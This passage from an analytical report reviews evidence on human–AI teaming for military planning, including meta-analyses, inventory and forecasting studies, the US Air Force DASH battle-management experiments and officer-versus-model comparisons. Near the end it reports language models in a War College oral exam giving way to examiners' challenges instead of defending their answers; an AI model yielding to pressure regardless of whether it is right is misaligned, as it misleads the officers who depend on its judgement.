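When the human was the stronger member, the team outperformed both members (*g* = +0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the team did much worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). A person made the final choice in more than 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A simpler explanation may be that people mostly stick to their own answers, as the radiologists did. This would reduce the team's performance only slightly when they are better than the AI, but a lot when they are worse.

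The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than their better member (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better (*g* = +0.19). Only 34 comparisons involved creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. For a brigade staff, choosing among three courses of action is a decision task, and drafting the order is a creation task. If the pattern carries over, working with a model is more likely to help the staff draft the order than choose the course of action.

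*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. An officer who never learns how earlier advice turned out has little basis for deciding when to follow new advice.

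The review also predates most research on language models. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked small samples. The 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis, yielded 1,955 comparisons. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons also included results for the AI alone, and in those the teams again did worse than their better member (*g* = −0.35). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to *g* = −0.20.

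Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This gives some support to dividing the work, for example by having an officer confirm the number of soldiers on the hill while a solver computes the load. But this was one of many features tested without correction for multiple comparisons, and other differences between the experiments might explain the result.

### Advice or conversation

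The strongest evidence against this pessimistic average is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, November 2026), which analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 71%, and a small Llama model from Meta 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points and working with the Llama model raised it by about 16, so in both cases the team was more accurate than either member alone.

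People also improved on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they weren't just copying. To check that their method did not produce such gains automatically, Riedl and Weidmann applied it to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. Almost all of those people's gain came from deferring to the AI when it was right, and they achieved only 21–38% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought. On every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone.

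A conversation probably helps because the person can supply a missing fact, ask for another method or question a step. The team then builds an answer together, whereas the formula assumes it chooses between two finished ones. Skill at working with a model is partly separate from skill at the task. The best solo performers were likely, but not certain, to stay near the top when they worked with a model. People who were better at inferring what the model knew collaborated better, although they were no better at solving problems alone. A headquarters that gives the model to its best planner may therefore not be giving it to the person who would use it best.

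Current models would get far more of these questions right than GPT-4o did, so a person would have much less to add. The study is therefore better evidence for preferring conversation to one-way advice than for any particular size of gain.

### People, a model and an algorithm in the stockroom

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a team that resembles a supply section, in which an algorithm calculates, a language model interprets and a person decides. In each period, the team chooses how much of a product to order. Unsold stock costs money to keep, and customers who find the product out of stock don't come back for it. Orders can arrive late or never, and the team isn't told when one has been lost.

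The algorithm is a standard tool from operations research (OR), the mathematical study of such decisions. It estimates average demand and its variability from past sales, sets a stock target, and orders enough to reach it, counting shipments on the way, up to a cap. It assumes that demand is stable and that every order arrives. The language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives the algorithm's recommendation, the product description, the dates and the sales history, and may order a different amount.

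Baek and colleagues first ran the software without people on 1,320 problems. They scored each run by its profit as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with no stock left over. The algorithm averaged 0.445, the model 0.494, and the model with the algorithm's recommendation 0.538. The algorithm was best when demand fluctuated around a constant level, because the model sometimes mistook noise for trends. When deliveries were unreliable, the algorithm scored 0.154 and the model with the algorithm's recommendation scored 0.385, because the model could infer that a shipment was never going to arrive.

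In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played three problems based on real sales data from the clothing retailer H&M. Modes and problems were randomly paired so that each participant would use every mode once, but some did not finish all three problems.

| Arrangement | Who sets each order | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | The algorithm | 0.376 |
| Model with algorithm | The model, after seeing the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
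| Mode A | A person, after seeing the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Mode B | A person, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Mode C | The model, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

Baek and colleagues compared Mode B, problem by problem, with the better of Mode A and the model working without a person, and found that Mode B did 10.2% better on average. This is complementarity, but the "human alone" in the comparison already had the algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do with no software at all.

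People helped by noticing what the model had missed. They changed its orders after sudden jumps in demand, and they ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. In the problem with lost orders, the model sometimes followed the algorithm and counted shipments that would never come, so people ordered more. A supply officer who suspects that a convoy has been destroyed makes the same correction.

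Mode C is close to the arrangement in which an officer sets limits and an agent executes. Its average was slightly below that of the model with no guidance. The model might have placed four bad orders before a participant could comment. Baek and colleagues caution that a better model or a better way of giving guidance could change the ranking.

A group working with a model can have a good average score even if nobody beats both their own solo score and the model's, because weak players might copy the model while strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues could not check this person by person because no participant played the same problem both with and without the model. They compared the distributions of scores instead. Suppose that 70% of people would score at most 0.5 if each could take the better of their own solo score and the model's, but only 20% of people working with the model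 score that low. Then at least 50% must have beaten both scores by working with the model. For each problem, Baek and colleagues looked for the score at which this difference was largest. They found that at least 60% of people beat both scores on one problem, at least 30% on another and at least 36% on the third.

These are minimum figures, and they are quite encouraging. However, the average personal gain was clearly above zero on only one of the three problems, and it was slightly negative on the blazer problem, where the model was strong. The experiment also used a fast, inexpensive model, and newer, better ones now exist. If a model never missed a lost shipment, people would lose one of the main ways they helped.

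### When nobody knows how good the model is

The students could watch their stock from one period to the next and learn something about the model's mistakes, but a headquarters may have a new model and an unfamiliar enemy. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) work out what someone in that position can safely do. Despite the title, they compare the team only with the human alone, so their result concerns guaranteed augmentation, which is necessary but not sufficient for complementarity.

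In this model, the person knows how accurate their own estimates are and how the AI's estimates relate to their own, but not how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. If they knew that too, they could benefit from any new information in the AI's estimate. Because they don't, they need a rule for combining the estimates that reduces error, or at least never increases it, at every level of AI accuracy they consider possible. Such a rule always exists if the AI's estimate is at least slightly informative and its errors are either unrelated to the person's or negatively correlated with them, so that the AI tends to be too low where the person is too high. The person starts with their own estimate and adjusts it cautiously, using the new information in the AI's.

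If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed improvement exists only when

γ < δ × *s*

Here δ is the smallest covariance the person is willing to assume between the AI's estimate and the truth, and γ is the largest covariance they think possible between the AI's errors and their own. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. The third term, *s*, is the share of the variance in the person's own estimates that is error. Shared errors are tolerable only if the AI is accurate enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to make up for them.

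Suppose an intelligence officer estimates how many hours the enemy's reserve needs to reach the river. The true time has a standard deviation of 4 hours, the officer's mean squared error is 4, and *s* is a quarter. The model's estimates also have a standard deviation of 4 hours, and the officer assumes their correlation with the truth is at least 0.5. Then δ is 0.5 × 4 × 4 = 8, so γ has to be below 2. The largest improvement the officer can guarantee by adding a fixed fraction of the model's estimate is (2 − γ)² ÷ 16. With unrelated errors, γ is 0 and the mean squared error falls from 4 to 3.75. If γ is 1, it falls only to 3.94, which is hardly worth the effort. If γ is −2, it falls to 3.

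Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments. They also tried prompts designed to make the model reason differently, for instance by arguing against the obvious answer. Only one of 12 attempts turned a positive correlation negative. In that case, combining the forecasts gave an error about 6% lower than the best use of the human forecasts alone.

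The figure of 0.96 probably overstates the problem. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, however independently they think. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.51, about twice what someone would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question, so there may be something odd in the data or the scoring. The social-science figure is more believable, but it still leaves little room for a guaranteed gain. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of forecasts about new businesses, also found no benefit from combining the best human's predictions with the best model's. Riedl and Weidmann found gains when people and models talked to each other, which neither of these studies allowed.

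### The officer's share as models improve

Return to the 100 bridges, and keep the officer at 70% while the model gets better. Their errors are independent again.

| Model's accuracy | Ceiling for the team | Most the officer can add, in percentage points | *b* needed if *a* = 0.8 | *b* needed if *a* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 14 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 98.5% | 3.5 | impossible | 0.41 |
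| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 | impossible | impossible |

If a model is right 95% of the time, an officer who wrongly overrules it in a fifth of the cases where only the model is right can't improve on it, even if he catches every error he can. If the model is right 99% of the time, wrongly overruling it in just one such case in 20 is enough to prevent any improvement. The table's figures are calculated from the formula, but something similar has happened in practice. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* cites a randomised trial of medical diagnosis in which a language model alone outperformed physicians, yet physicians with access to the model did no better than those without it.

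In chess, teams of people and programs beat both the best players and the best programs in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, according to *Modeling the Centaur*. The programs later got stronger, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes from this that a human contribution that helps an imperfect machine can become neutral or even harmful when the machine improves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, reports that chess skill also became less predictive of who would win, while skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the programs mattered more.

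In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) expect a similar shift in other work, towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing the systems. They concede that this shift is barely visible in labour-market data so far. However, a checker who often rejects good answers can make the results worse than those of a very accurate model working alone.

War differs from chess in ways that favour the officer. Both chess players see the whole board, but a commander sees only part of the battlefield, and the enemy tries to falsify that part. A model that is right 99% of the time on exercise data may do much worse against an opponent who has learned which cues it relies on. The medical, classroom and stockroom studies had no such opponent. The US Air Force's experiments with battle managers come closer to these conditions.

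An officer can also find out things that the model hasn't been told. If the company on the hill had never reported its 40 extra soldiers, somebody would have had to call and ask. When the model is strong, a call like that is probably a better use of the officer's time than making a second estimate from the same data. The officer also has to decide how much risk to a helicopter crew the water justifies, and because that question has no correct answer, the model can't be more accurate on it.

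## Air Force experiments with battle managers, 2025–2026

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the US Air Force held five experiments in Las Vegas in which battle managers tried new AI software in simulated operations. Four were Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, and the fifth, known as MASH, combined several tools. Because the participants are professional battle managers, the experiments are more relevant to command and control than studies of students or radiologists. But they provide little evidence about complementarity, because most of the published figures describe the software alone rather than people using it.

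Each experiment lasted two weeks. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes the routine. Battle managers first played through a scenario with the tools they use at their home stations while developers watched. The developers then wrote software to help with the decisions they had seen, tried it in similar scenarios, and revised it based on the battle managers' comments.

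The Air Force takes the tasks from its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, a description of C2 rather than an AI model. It breaks C2 into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). The experiments have covered three of the 13: deciding what to do about an object, matching a weapon or other system to that job, and building a full course of action around the match.

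| Experiment | Date | Decision | Operators | Software teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | April 2025 | What to do about an object or unit | American and Canadian | Four from industry, one military |
| DASH-2 | July 2025 | Which weapon or other system to use | American | Six from industry, one military |
| DASH-3 | September 2025 | How to build a full course of action | American, Canadian and British | Six from industry, one military |
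| MASH | May 2026 | All three in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force | Six from industry, one military |
| DASH, July 2026 | July 2026 | What to do about a target, and how to build a course of action | US Air Force and Space Force | Industry and military, number not given |

Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who then commanded the squadron that hosts the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the aim was to show that "the process was better", not that one vendor had beaten another. The Air Force also uses the results to write requirements for software it may buy later. These aims are sensible for a two-week sprint, but an experiment can meet them without measuring the team's accuracy.

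### DASH-1: a sevenfold speed-up

The first round dealt with what the Air Force calls perceiving an actionable entity. The software had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable, such as striking an enemy, rescuing someone or resupplying a friendly unit. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official press release, gave initial results from Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the series. On average, battle managers took a seventh as long to make decisions with the software as without it. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, while making about as many errors as they did.

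Only the sevenfold speed increase describes people and software together, while the other figures describe the software's output alone. The release therefore shows that the team was faster and that the software was about as accurate as a person, but not how accurate the team was. A crew could become seven times faster by using good suggestions well or by accepting suggestions without checking them.

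The number of valid solutions tripled, but they were spread over more than twice as many problems, so the number per problem rose by less than half. Most of the gain came from problems that the people alone never reached. That could matter a great deal in a real battle, where an unanswered problem may lead to the loss of an aircraft.

The order of the runs also favoured the software. The battle managers played the baseline scenario first and a "similar but not identical" one later, after days of practice and of explaining their work to developers. Practice may account for some of the sevenfold change, though probably not all of it. The developers needed the baseline to know what to build, so the Air Force could hardly have reversed the order, but it could have added another run without the software at the end.

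### DASH-2: ten options in eight seconds

In July 2025 the developers had to help battle managers "match effectors". An effector is anything that can produce the desired effect on a target, such as a missile or a jammer. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes the 45-minute practice runs. When an order arrived, the software read it and ranked the available effectors, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from the list. One airman said the process had taken about ten minutes in the baseline run.

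Officials have described the speed-up in several ways:

- Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes.
- Col. John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, said the software made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many.
- Ohlund also said that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

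By Claude's figures, the wait for a list of options fell by a factor of 120. The time per option fell from 320 seconds to 0.8 seconds, which is the 400-fold gain in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Both gains are far above Ohlund's factor of 16. His 6,000 solutions also come to about 300 per problem, not ten, so these figures can't all describe the same measurement. Perhaps the ten were a shortlist, and perhaps the factor of 16 includes some time for people to read it. A commander needs to know how long it takes to get from receiving an order to making a sound decision. That has to include the time people spend checking, since nobody can read 300 options per problem.

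Claude's account of quality was also more cautious than the press release issued a few days earlier. Henley's release was headlined *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, but its text described the software's accuracy only as "on par with human performance". In the release, Col. Jonathan Zall, who devised the Transformational Model, said that human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical". Claude told reporters that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a recommendation to use a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud.

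Both accounts can be true if the battle managers made as many mistakes as the software. According to the release, about 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. At 70%, a list of ten options contains three invalid ones on average. The release doesn't give the battle managers' rate, but if it was similar, the software matched a poor standard. Claude's description is more useful to an operator because it identifies a kind of mistake to look for.

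Finney told DefenseScoop that some of the wrong answers occurred because the Air Force had not given the software any weather variables. A battle manager considers clouds automatically. Adding a weather feed would fix this problem, and newer models might prompt users for one, but the software will lack some other information in the next operation, so someone on the crew has to know what is missing.

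The software also suggested options that the people would have missed. The scenario included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, which air battle managers rarely use. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The suggestions that help him most concern the equipment he knows least about, so he might not notice if one of them was wrong.

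### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

The third round required complete courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan an airstrike, reroute aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal, and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software could produce a plan in under a minute, allowing for risk, fuel, timing and routes, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid.

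Ohlund explained to Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*) why the comparison was harder on people than it looks. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, gave them an hour, and kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The operators also had to work with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew.

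Before the experiment, the people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets on the performance of missiles and jammers. The people often forgot or misremembered details, while the best software retained everything. But developers at the company behind the 97% score had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something their program could use.

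It was fair to test the operators under stress and on unfamiliar problems, because a war would bring both, and an officer who can't remember a jammer's range is at a disadvantage. But these conditions make the 48% a poor estimate of how an experienced joint staff would perform on a familiar problem. The data preparation is a more serious difficulty, because people did that work before the clock started and the operators had no equivalent help. If the operators had received the same clean tables with a search box, some of the gap might have disappeared, and that part would be due to good preparation rather than AI.

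The comparison also sets the best tool against typical human performance. Suppose each of seven tools has an 85% chance of producing a valid plan, and judges score 20 plans from each. The best of the seven would score about 95% on average, by chance alone. Chance of this kind can't explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but it is a reason to expect the winning tool to do somewhat worse next time. Finney had said that the sprints weren't meant to rank vendors, so an average across all the tools would have suited the sprints' purpose better.

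These are also percentages of plans rather than of problems solved, so a crew that gets half its plans wrong doesn't necessarily fail half its missions. If a crew draws up three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being valid, it has at least one valid plan 86% of the time. Whether the operation succeeds then depends on whether the crew recognises that plan. In practice, 86% is probably too high because a crew's errors will be related. A misremembered missile range, for example, would affect all three plans.

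The published DASH-3 figures do not include a score for operators working with the software. A simple calculation suggests that this score could easily have been lower than the tool's. Suppose that a crew's chosen plan had a 48% chance of being valid and the tool's had a 97% chance, with independent errors. Only the tool would be right on about 50% of problems, and only the crew on 1.4%. Even if the crew overrode the tool every time only the crew was right, the team would do worse than the tool alone if the crew also rejected the tool's plan in more than about one in 35 of the cases where only the tool was right.

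A crew can also improve a plan rather than just accept or reject it. Operator Lt. Ashley Nguyen described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a solid starting point, and said her trust in the software had grown. This division of labour sounds productive, but without a score for the finished plans, nobody outside the experiment can tell whether the crews' changes made the plans better or worse.

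DASH-3 did little to settle the weather problem. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so human controllers announced its effects, such as a closed airfield. Ohlund said weather had not been a primary focus, although Finney called it a key focus in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. A tool could therefore score well without showing that it would match sensors to cloud cover correctly.

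Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six industry tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps towards an executable plan. He told SIGNAL Media that the Air Force had "just grasped the edge" of this one step. In the same interview he used "human on the loop" to mean that the computer makes and prioritises all the recommendations and a person makes the final decisions. By the usual definition, that person is still in the loop because nothing happens without their approval, but Ohlund's usage draws attention to how little of the reasoning they may have done.

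### Chaining the tools together

MASH, held in May 2026, combined the three decisions. One program recommended actions against a target, another ranked the capabilities that could carry out each action, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other help the best matches would need. Different companies wrote the three programs for each run. An "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them, and operators saw the same interface whichever programs were running. Space Force members served as operators for the first time in the series.

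A chain like this needs much more reliable components than a single tool does. If each step is right 97% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the plan, a three-step chain produces a correct plan 91% of the time and a 13-step chain only 67% of the time. People checking the work between steps could catch some of these errors, but checking would use up some of the time the software had saved.

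The Air Force has released hardly any numbers. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2 July 2026), Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that the early trends resembled those of previous rounds. The one specific figure came from an operator, Capt. Adam Sochia, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the software.

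Sochia's comparison covers people using the software, so it is more informative about teams than a figure like eight seconds. The tools in earlier rounds produced their options in seconds, so his team probably spent most of those ten minutes reading, discussing and deciding. But the comparison is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had a week's practice. If the fivefold gain is about right, it is large but much smaller than 400-fold.

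The quality of the plans is harder to judge. In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory reported a "remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of plans submitted in the second week. The release doesn't give the size of the increase or describe how the laboratory measured quality. The operators also served as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting behind them. This arrangement is excellent for improving software but less suited to judging whether it works, because the operators had spent a week helping to shape it.

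MASH also made the limits of the operators' authority clearer. Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager can't order a space or cyber operation. The battle manager only prepares options for a commander who can, so the quality of a plan depends partly on whether that commander can understand the risks.

Another DASH followed in July 2026, and the Air Force reported on it in September. A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) lists the tasks as recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. A Space Force Guardian led the crew. According to Henley's article under the same headline, the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during an operation. Ohlund said the work had focused on problems with no perfect answer and on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what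 others choose.

The laboratory's software compared baseline runs with runs that used the vendors' tools, and immediately showed the results to operators and developers. This comes close to properly measuring what the tools add, but the article describes the results only as "process execution metrics" and gives no values. Frost said that a well-designed team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but gave no figures either. The laboratory had also collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2, but Henley's release on that round gives only the general finding that AI can speed up decisions while people remain central to the process.

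A harder scenario also needs a different kind of score. Judges can agree that an infrared weapon won't work through cloud, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a commander should risk two tankers to keep a bomber available. A count of "valid" plans would therefore miss much of what the July round was designed to test.

### Which tools used language models

The Air Force usually calls the software "machines" or "microservices" (small programs that each do one job within a larger system) and rarely explains what is inside them. DefenseScoop didn't name the companies in DASH-2, at the Air Force's request, and the Air Force didn't name those in DASH-3 either. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH-1 tools as "agentic AI", so they probably included language models, but the description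 doesn't establish that every tool had one.

One company, Raft, has identified itself, in an announcement carried by Defense and Munitions, as having demonstrated two connected products at a DASH event. StarSage made the decisions, while a platform called AI Mission System combined data, agents, and "limited and large language models". Together they processed simulated radar, data links, chat messages and voice. Raft didn't give the event's number, but it used the term "BattleEffects", the Air Force's name for the output in DASH-1. Raft claims that StarSage recognised hostile formations and responded to them within two seconds in 99% of cases. This was a narrow task, and a language model may have done no more than read the messages.

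Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations in DASH-3, and warned that language models might not know military jargon and acronyms, so some of the tools probably contained language models. His remarks do not show whether the 97% tool did.

The Air Force hasn't said that any of the tools worked without a language model. The two DASH-2 tools that produced 6,000 solutions an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds, look more like conventional search programs that work through combinations of weapons and targets, but this is a guess based on their speed. A language model could still have read the orders or written the explanations. The DASH results are therefore evidence about AI software for battle managers in general, and can't show how much a language model contributed or how much better a current one would do.

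### Measuring the team

A test for complementarity needs three arms: people with the tool, people without it, and the tool alone. The July 2026 runs with and without vendors' software already resemble the first two. The organisers could add the third with little extra work by submitting the tool's top-ranked plan for each problem unchanged.

A crew can't be tested on the same problem twice, because it would remember its first answer. Suppose 12 crews and 40 problems are available, with the problems split into two sets of 20. Six crews solve set A alone and set B with the tool, and the other six do the opposite. The tool also solves both sets alone. Every problem then has answers from crews working alone, crews using the tool, and the tool alone. Within each group of six, half the crews should start with the tool, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

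The developers would have to stop changing the software before the test began. Both groups of crews would need the same time limit and the same clean, searchable data, and the organisers should record the hours spent preparing it. Otherwise the tool would again get credit for its developers' work on the spreadsheets.

Experts who took no part in the sprint should judge the final plans without knowing where they came from. The plans would need a common format, because a plan with every fuel figure given to the litre is easy to recognise as a machine's. For problems with no perfect answer, several experts could rank the plans independently, and how much they disagreed would also be a finding.

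Some problems should also contain a fact only the people receive, such as a radio report of cloud over the target. Others should depend on a detail the software is more likely to retain, such as a jammer's range on page 17 of the briefing. The laboratory could compare the tool's plan with the crew's final one to count how often crews corrected a bad plan and how often they spoiled a good one. It should also record the total time to a decision, including time spent checking.

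The main practical difficulty is sample size. DASH-2 had about 20 problems, and 20 plans per arm would be enough to detect a gap as large as 48% against 97%. But an experiment would need nearly 700 independent plans per arm to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a team that is right 90% of the time from a tool that is right 85% of the time. Using the same problems in every arm would reduce that number, but 40 problems would probably still be too few. To collect enough plans, the Air Force would have to keep one version of a tool unchanged over several sprints, and so far its developers have rewritten their software in every sprint.

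## How models and officers differ in planning and crisis judgement

Many questions that a headquarters faces have no known right answer, even afterwards. If a brigade takes a bridge by the main road, nobody learns how an attack along the forest track would have gone. To compare officers with models on such questions, an experimenter has to choose a standard, such as a list of facts, the choices of human experts, an examiner's mark or the law, and that choice greatly affects the results.

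### Six officers and three models

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave the same ten battle scenarios to six officers and three language models. The officers were two newly graduated second lieutenants, two captains with about 15 years' service and two colonels with more than 32. The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

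The scenarios came from GHQ, a company that sells miniature tanks and ships for hobby wargames. The researchers removed names, dates and places, and changed "Sherman" to "medium tank", so that the models could not answer by recalling what had happened. Officers and models then answered the same series of questions. They assessed both sides, proposed opening moves, debated the plan from several advisers' points of view, adapted to a surprise such as a supply failure, and explained the outcome.

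For each battle, the researchers had drawn up a list of 30 facts, such as the loss of an objective or the timing of reinforcements. Two military officers, who did not know whether a person or a model had written an answer, marked which facts it contained. Precision is the share of an answer's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the 30 facts that it includes. The final score combines them:

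F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with 25 of the 30 facts and three false statements has a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.86. One more correct fact raises the F1 to 0.88.

The best officer, a captain, scored 0.893, compared with 0.874 for Claude, 0.865 for o3 and 0.806 for DeepSeek. The gap between that captain and Claude amounts to about one fact per battle. The two captains averaged 0.877, so the other scored about 0.861, below both Claude and o3. The captains differed from each other more than the better one differed from Claude. Doumanas and colleagues ran no significance tests, and six officers are too few to compare by rank or experience. Claude took 56 seconds per scenario on average, while the second lieutenants took about two hours and 40 minutes.

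In the written comparison, officers were better at reading terrain, including lines of sight, chokepoints and positions for artillery. Claude was better at tracing consequences through several steps, for example from the rules for opening fire at an aid post to the legal and political trouble that might result. Officers rarely considered non-military consequences unless a question prompted them to. This may partly reflect effort, since a model can add a paragraph on the press in a second, while an officer two hours into the task may not bother.

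These differences suggest a sensible division of labour: the model traces consequences and the officer checks the ground. However, no officer in the study worked with a model, so the study provides no direct evidence that the two complement each other.

The list of facts is also weaker than it looks, because one of the scenarios that Doumanas and colleagues call historical battles never happened. NATO and the Warsaw Pact did not fight on the North German Plain in 1977. The "facts" about that battle can only come from the game's designer, so a high score means agreeing with the designer. The researchers also checked their anonymisation by asking the models to name each battle. The models always failed, but the 1977 battle had no correct name for them to give.

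Each model answered every scenario five times in fresh sessions, but the researchers scored only the fifth answer. In one passage they say they chose the fifth run in advance because reasoning tends to settle down in later runs, which makes little sense if nothing carries over between sessions. In another they say they chose it because its reasoning was the most complete, which would favour the models. They published all the answers, so somebody could score the other four.

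Even a perfect scoring list would measure only how well people and models describe one course of events, but a commander needs a plan that works. A plan better than the one in the scenario might earn no points.

### Credible advice without better results

A model can give reasonable advice without helping the person who receives it. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, using a simulator made by the training company CAE and threats that the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) helped design. Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, protected a sensitive site using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle.

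The assistant used three OpenAI models. One, o1, wrote an overall plan at the start. The faster o1-mini suggested a next step as the situation changed, and GPT-4o answered questions. Each participant worked with and without the assistant at two tempos, a low one with five threats in sequence and a high one with 14 threats that could overlap.

At the low tempo, the assistant made no clear difference. At the high tempo, participants investigated 83.6% of threats without it and 67.1% with it, or about two fewer of the 14. The share they fully resolved was almost the same, at 42.1% without it and 41.4% with it. Participants with the assistant therefore resolved more of the threats they investigated, so its advice may have helped once they were dealing with a threat. However, a threat left uninvestigated could be the most important one. Eye-tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth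 of their time looking at the assistant, which left less time for the simulation.

Price and colleagues read the advice and judged most of it credible, but the assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water, and offered extra armed units that did not exist. It also had no data on where the units were, which made it hard to set priorities when several threats appeared at once.

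Officers might have used the advice better than these novices did, and engineers could supply the missing positions and put less text on the screen. The study also has no score for the assistant working alone, so it can't test complementarity. It does show that credible advice can fail to produce even augmentation, which comparing officers' answers with models' answers would not reveal.

### The War College examination

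An oral examination allows follow-up questions, unlike a list of 30 facts. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) describe giving four models the oral examination that senior officers take at the college. ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 took it in February and March 2026, answering aloud without the course readings, and all passed. Claude averaged 3.98 on the college's 4.333-point scale, and the others averaged between 3.28 and 3.38.

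The eight examiners knew they were marking work by language models, and their standards varied. One gave marks averaging in the A range but predicted below-average to failing grades in a later survey. Still, six of the eight rated the models average or better compared with graduating students.

The models did worse when challenged, and all four tended to give way instead of defending a position. When an examiner questioned Claude about a planning error, it answered, "Of course. You're right." Boyce and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but a model should give way if it has made a mistake. A better test would have examiners object equally often to good and bad answers, and count how often the model gives way in each case. The difference is important in a headquarters, where a staff officer who correctly reports a ford across the river has to keep saying so when the commander doubts her.

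### Crisis games with human experts

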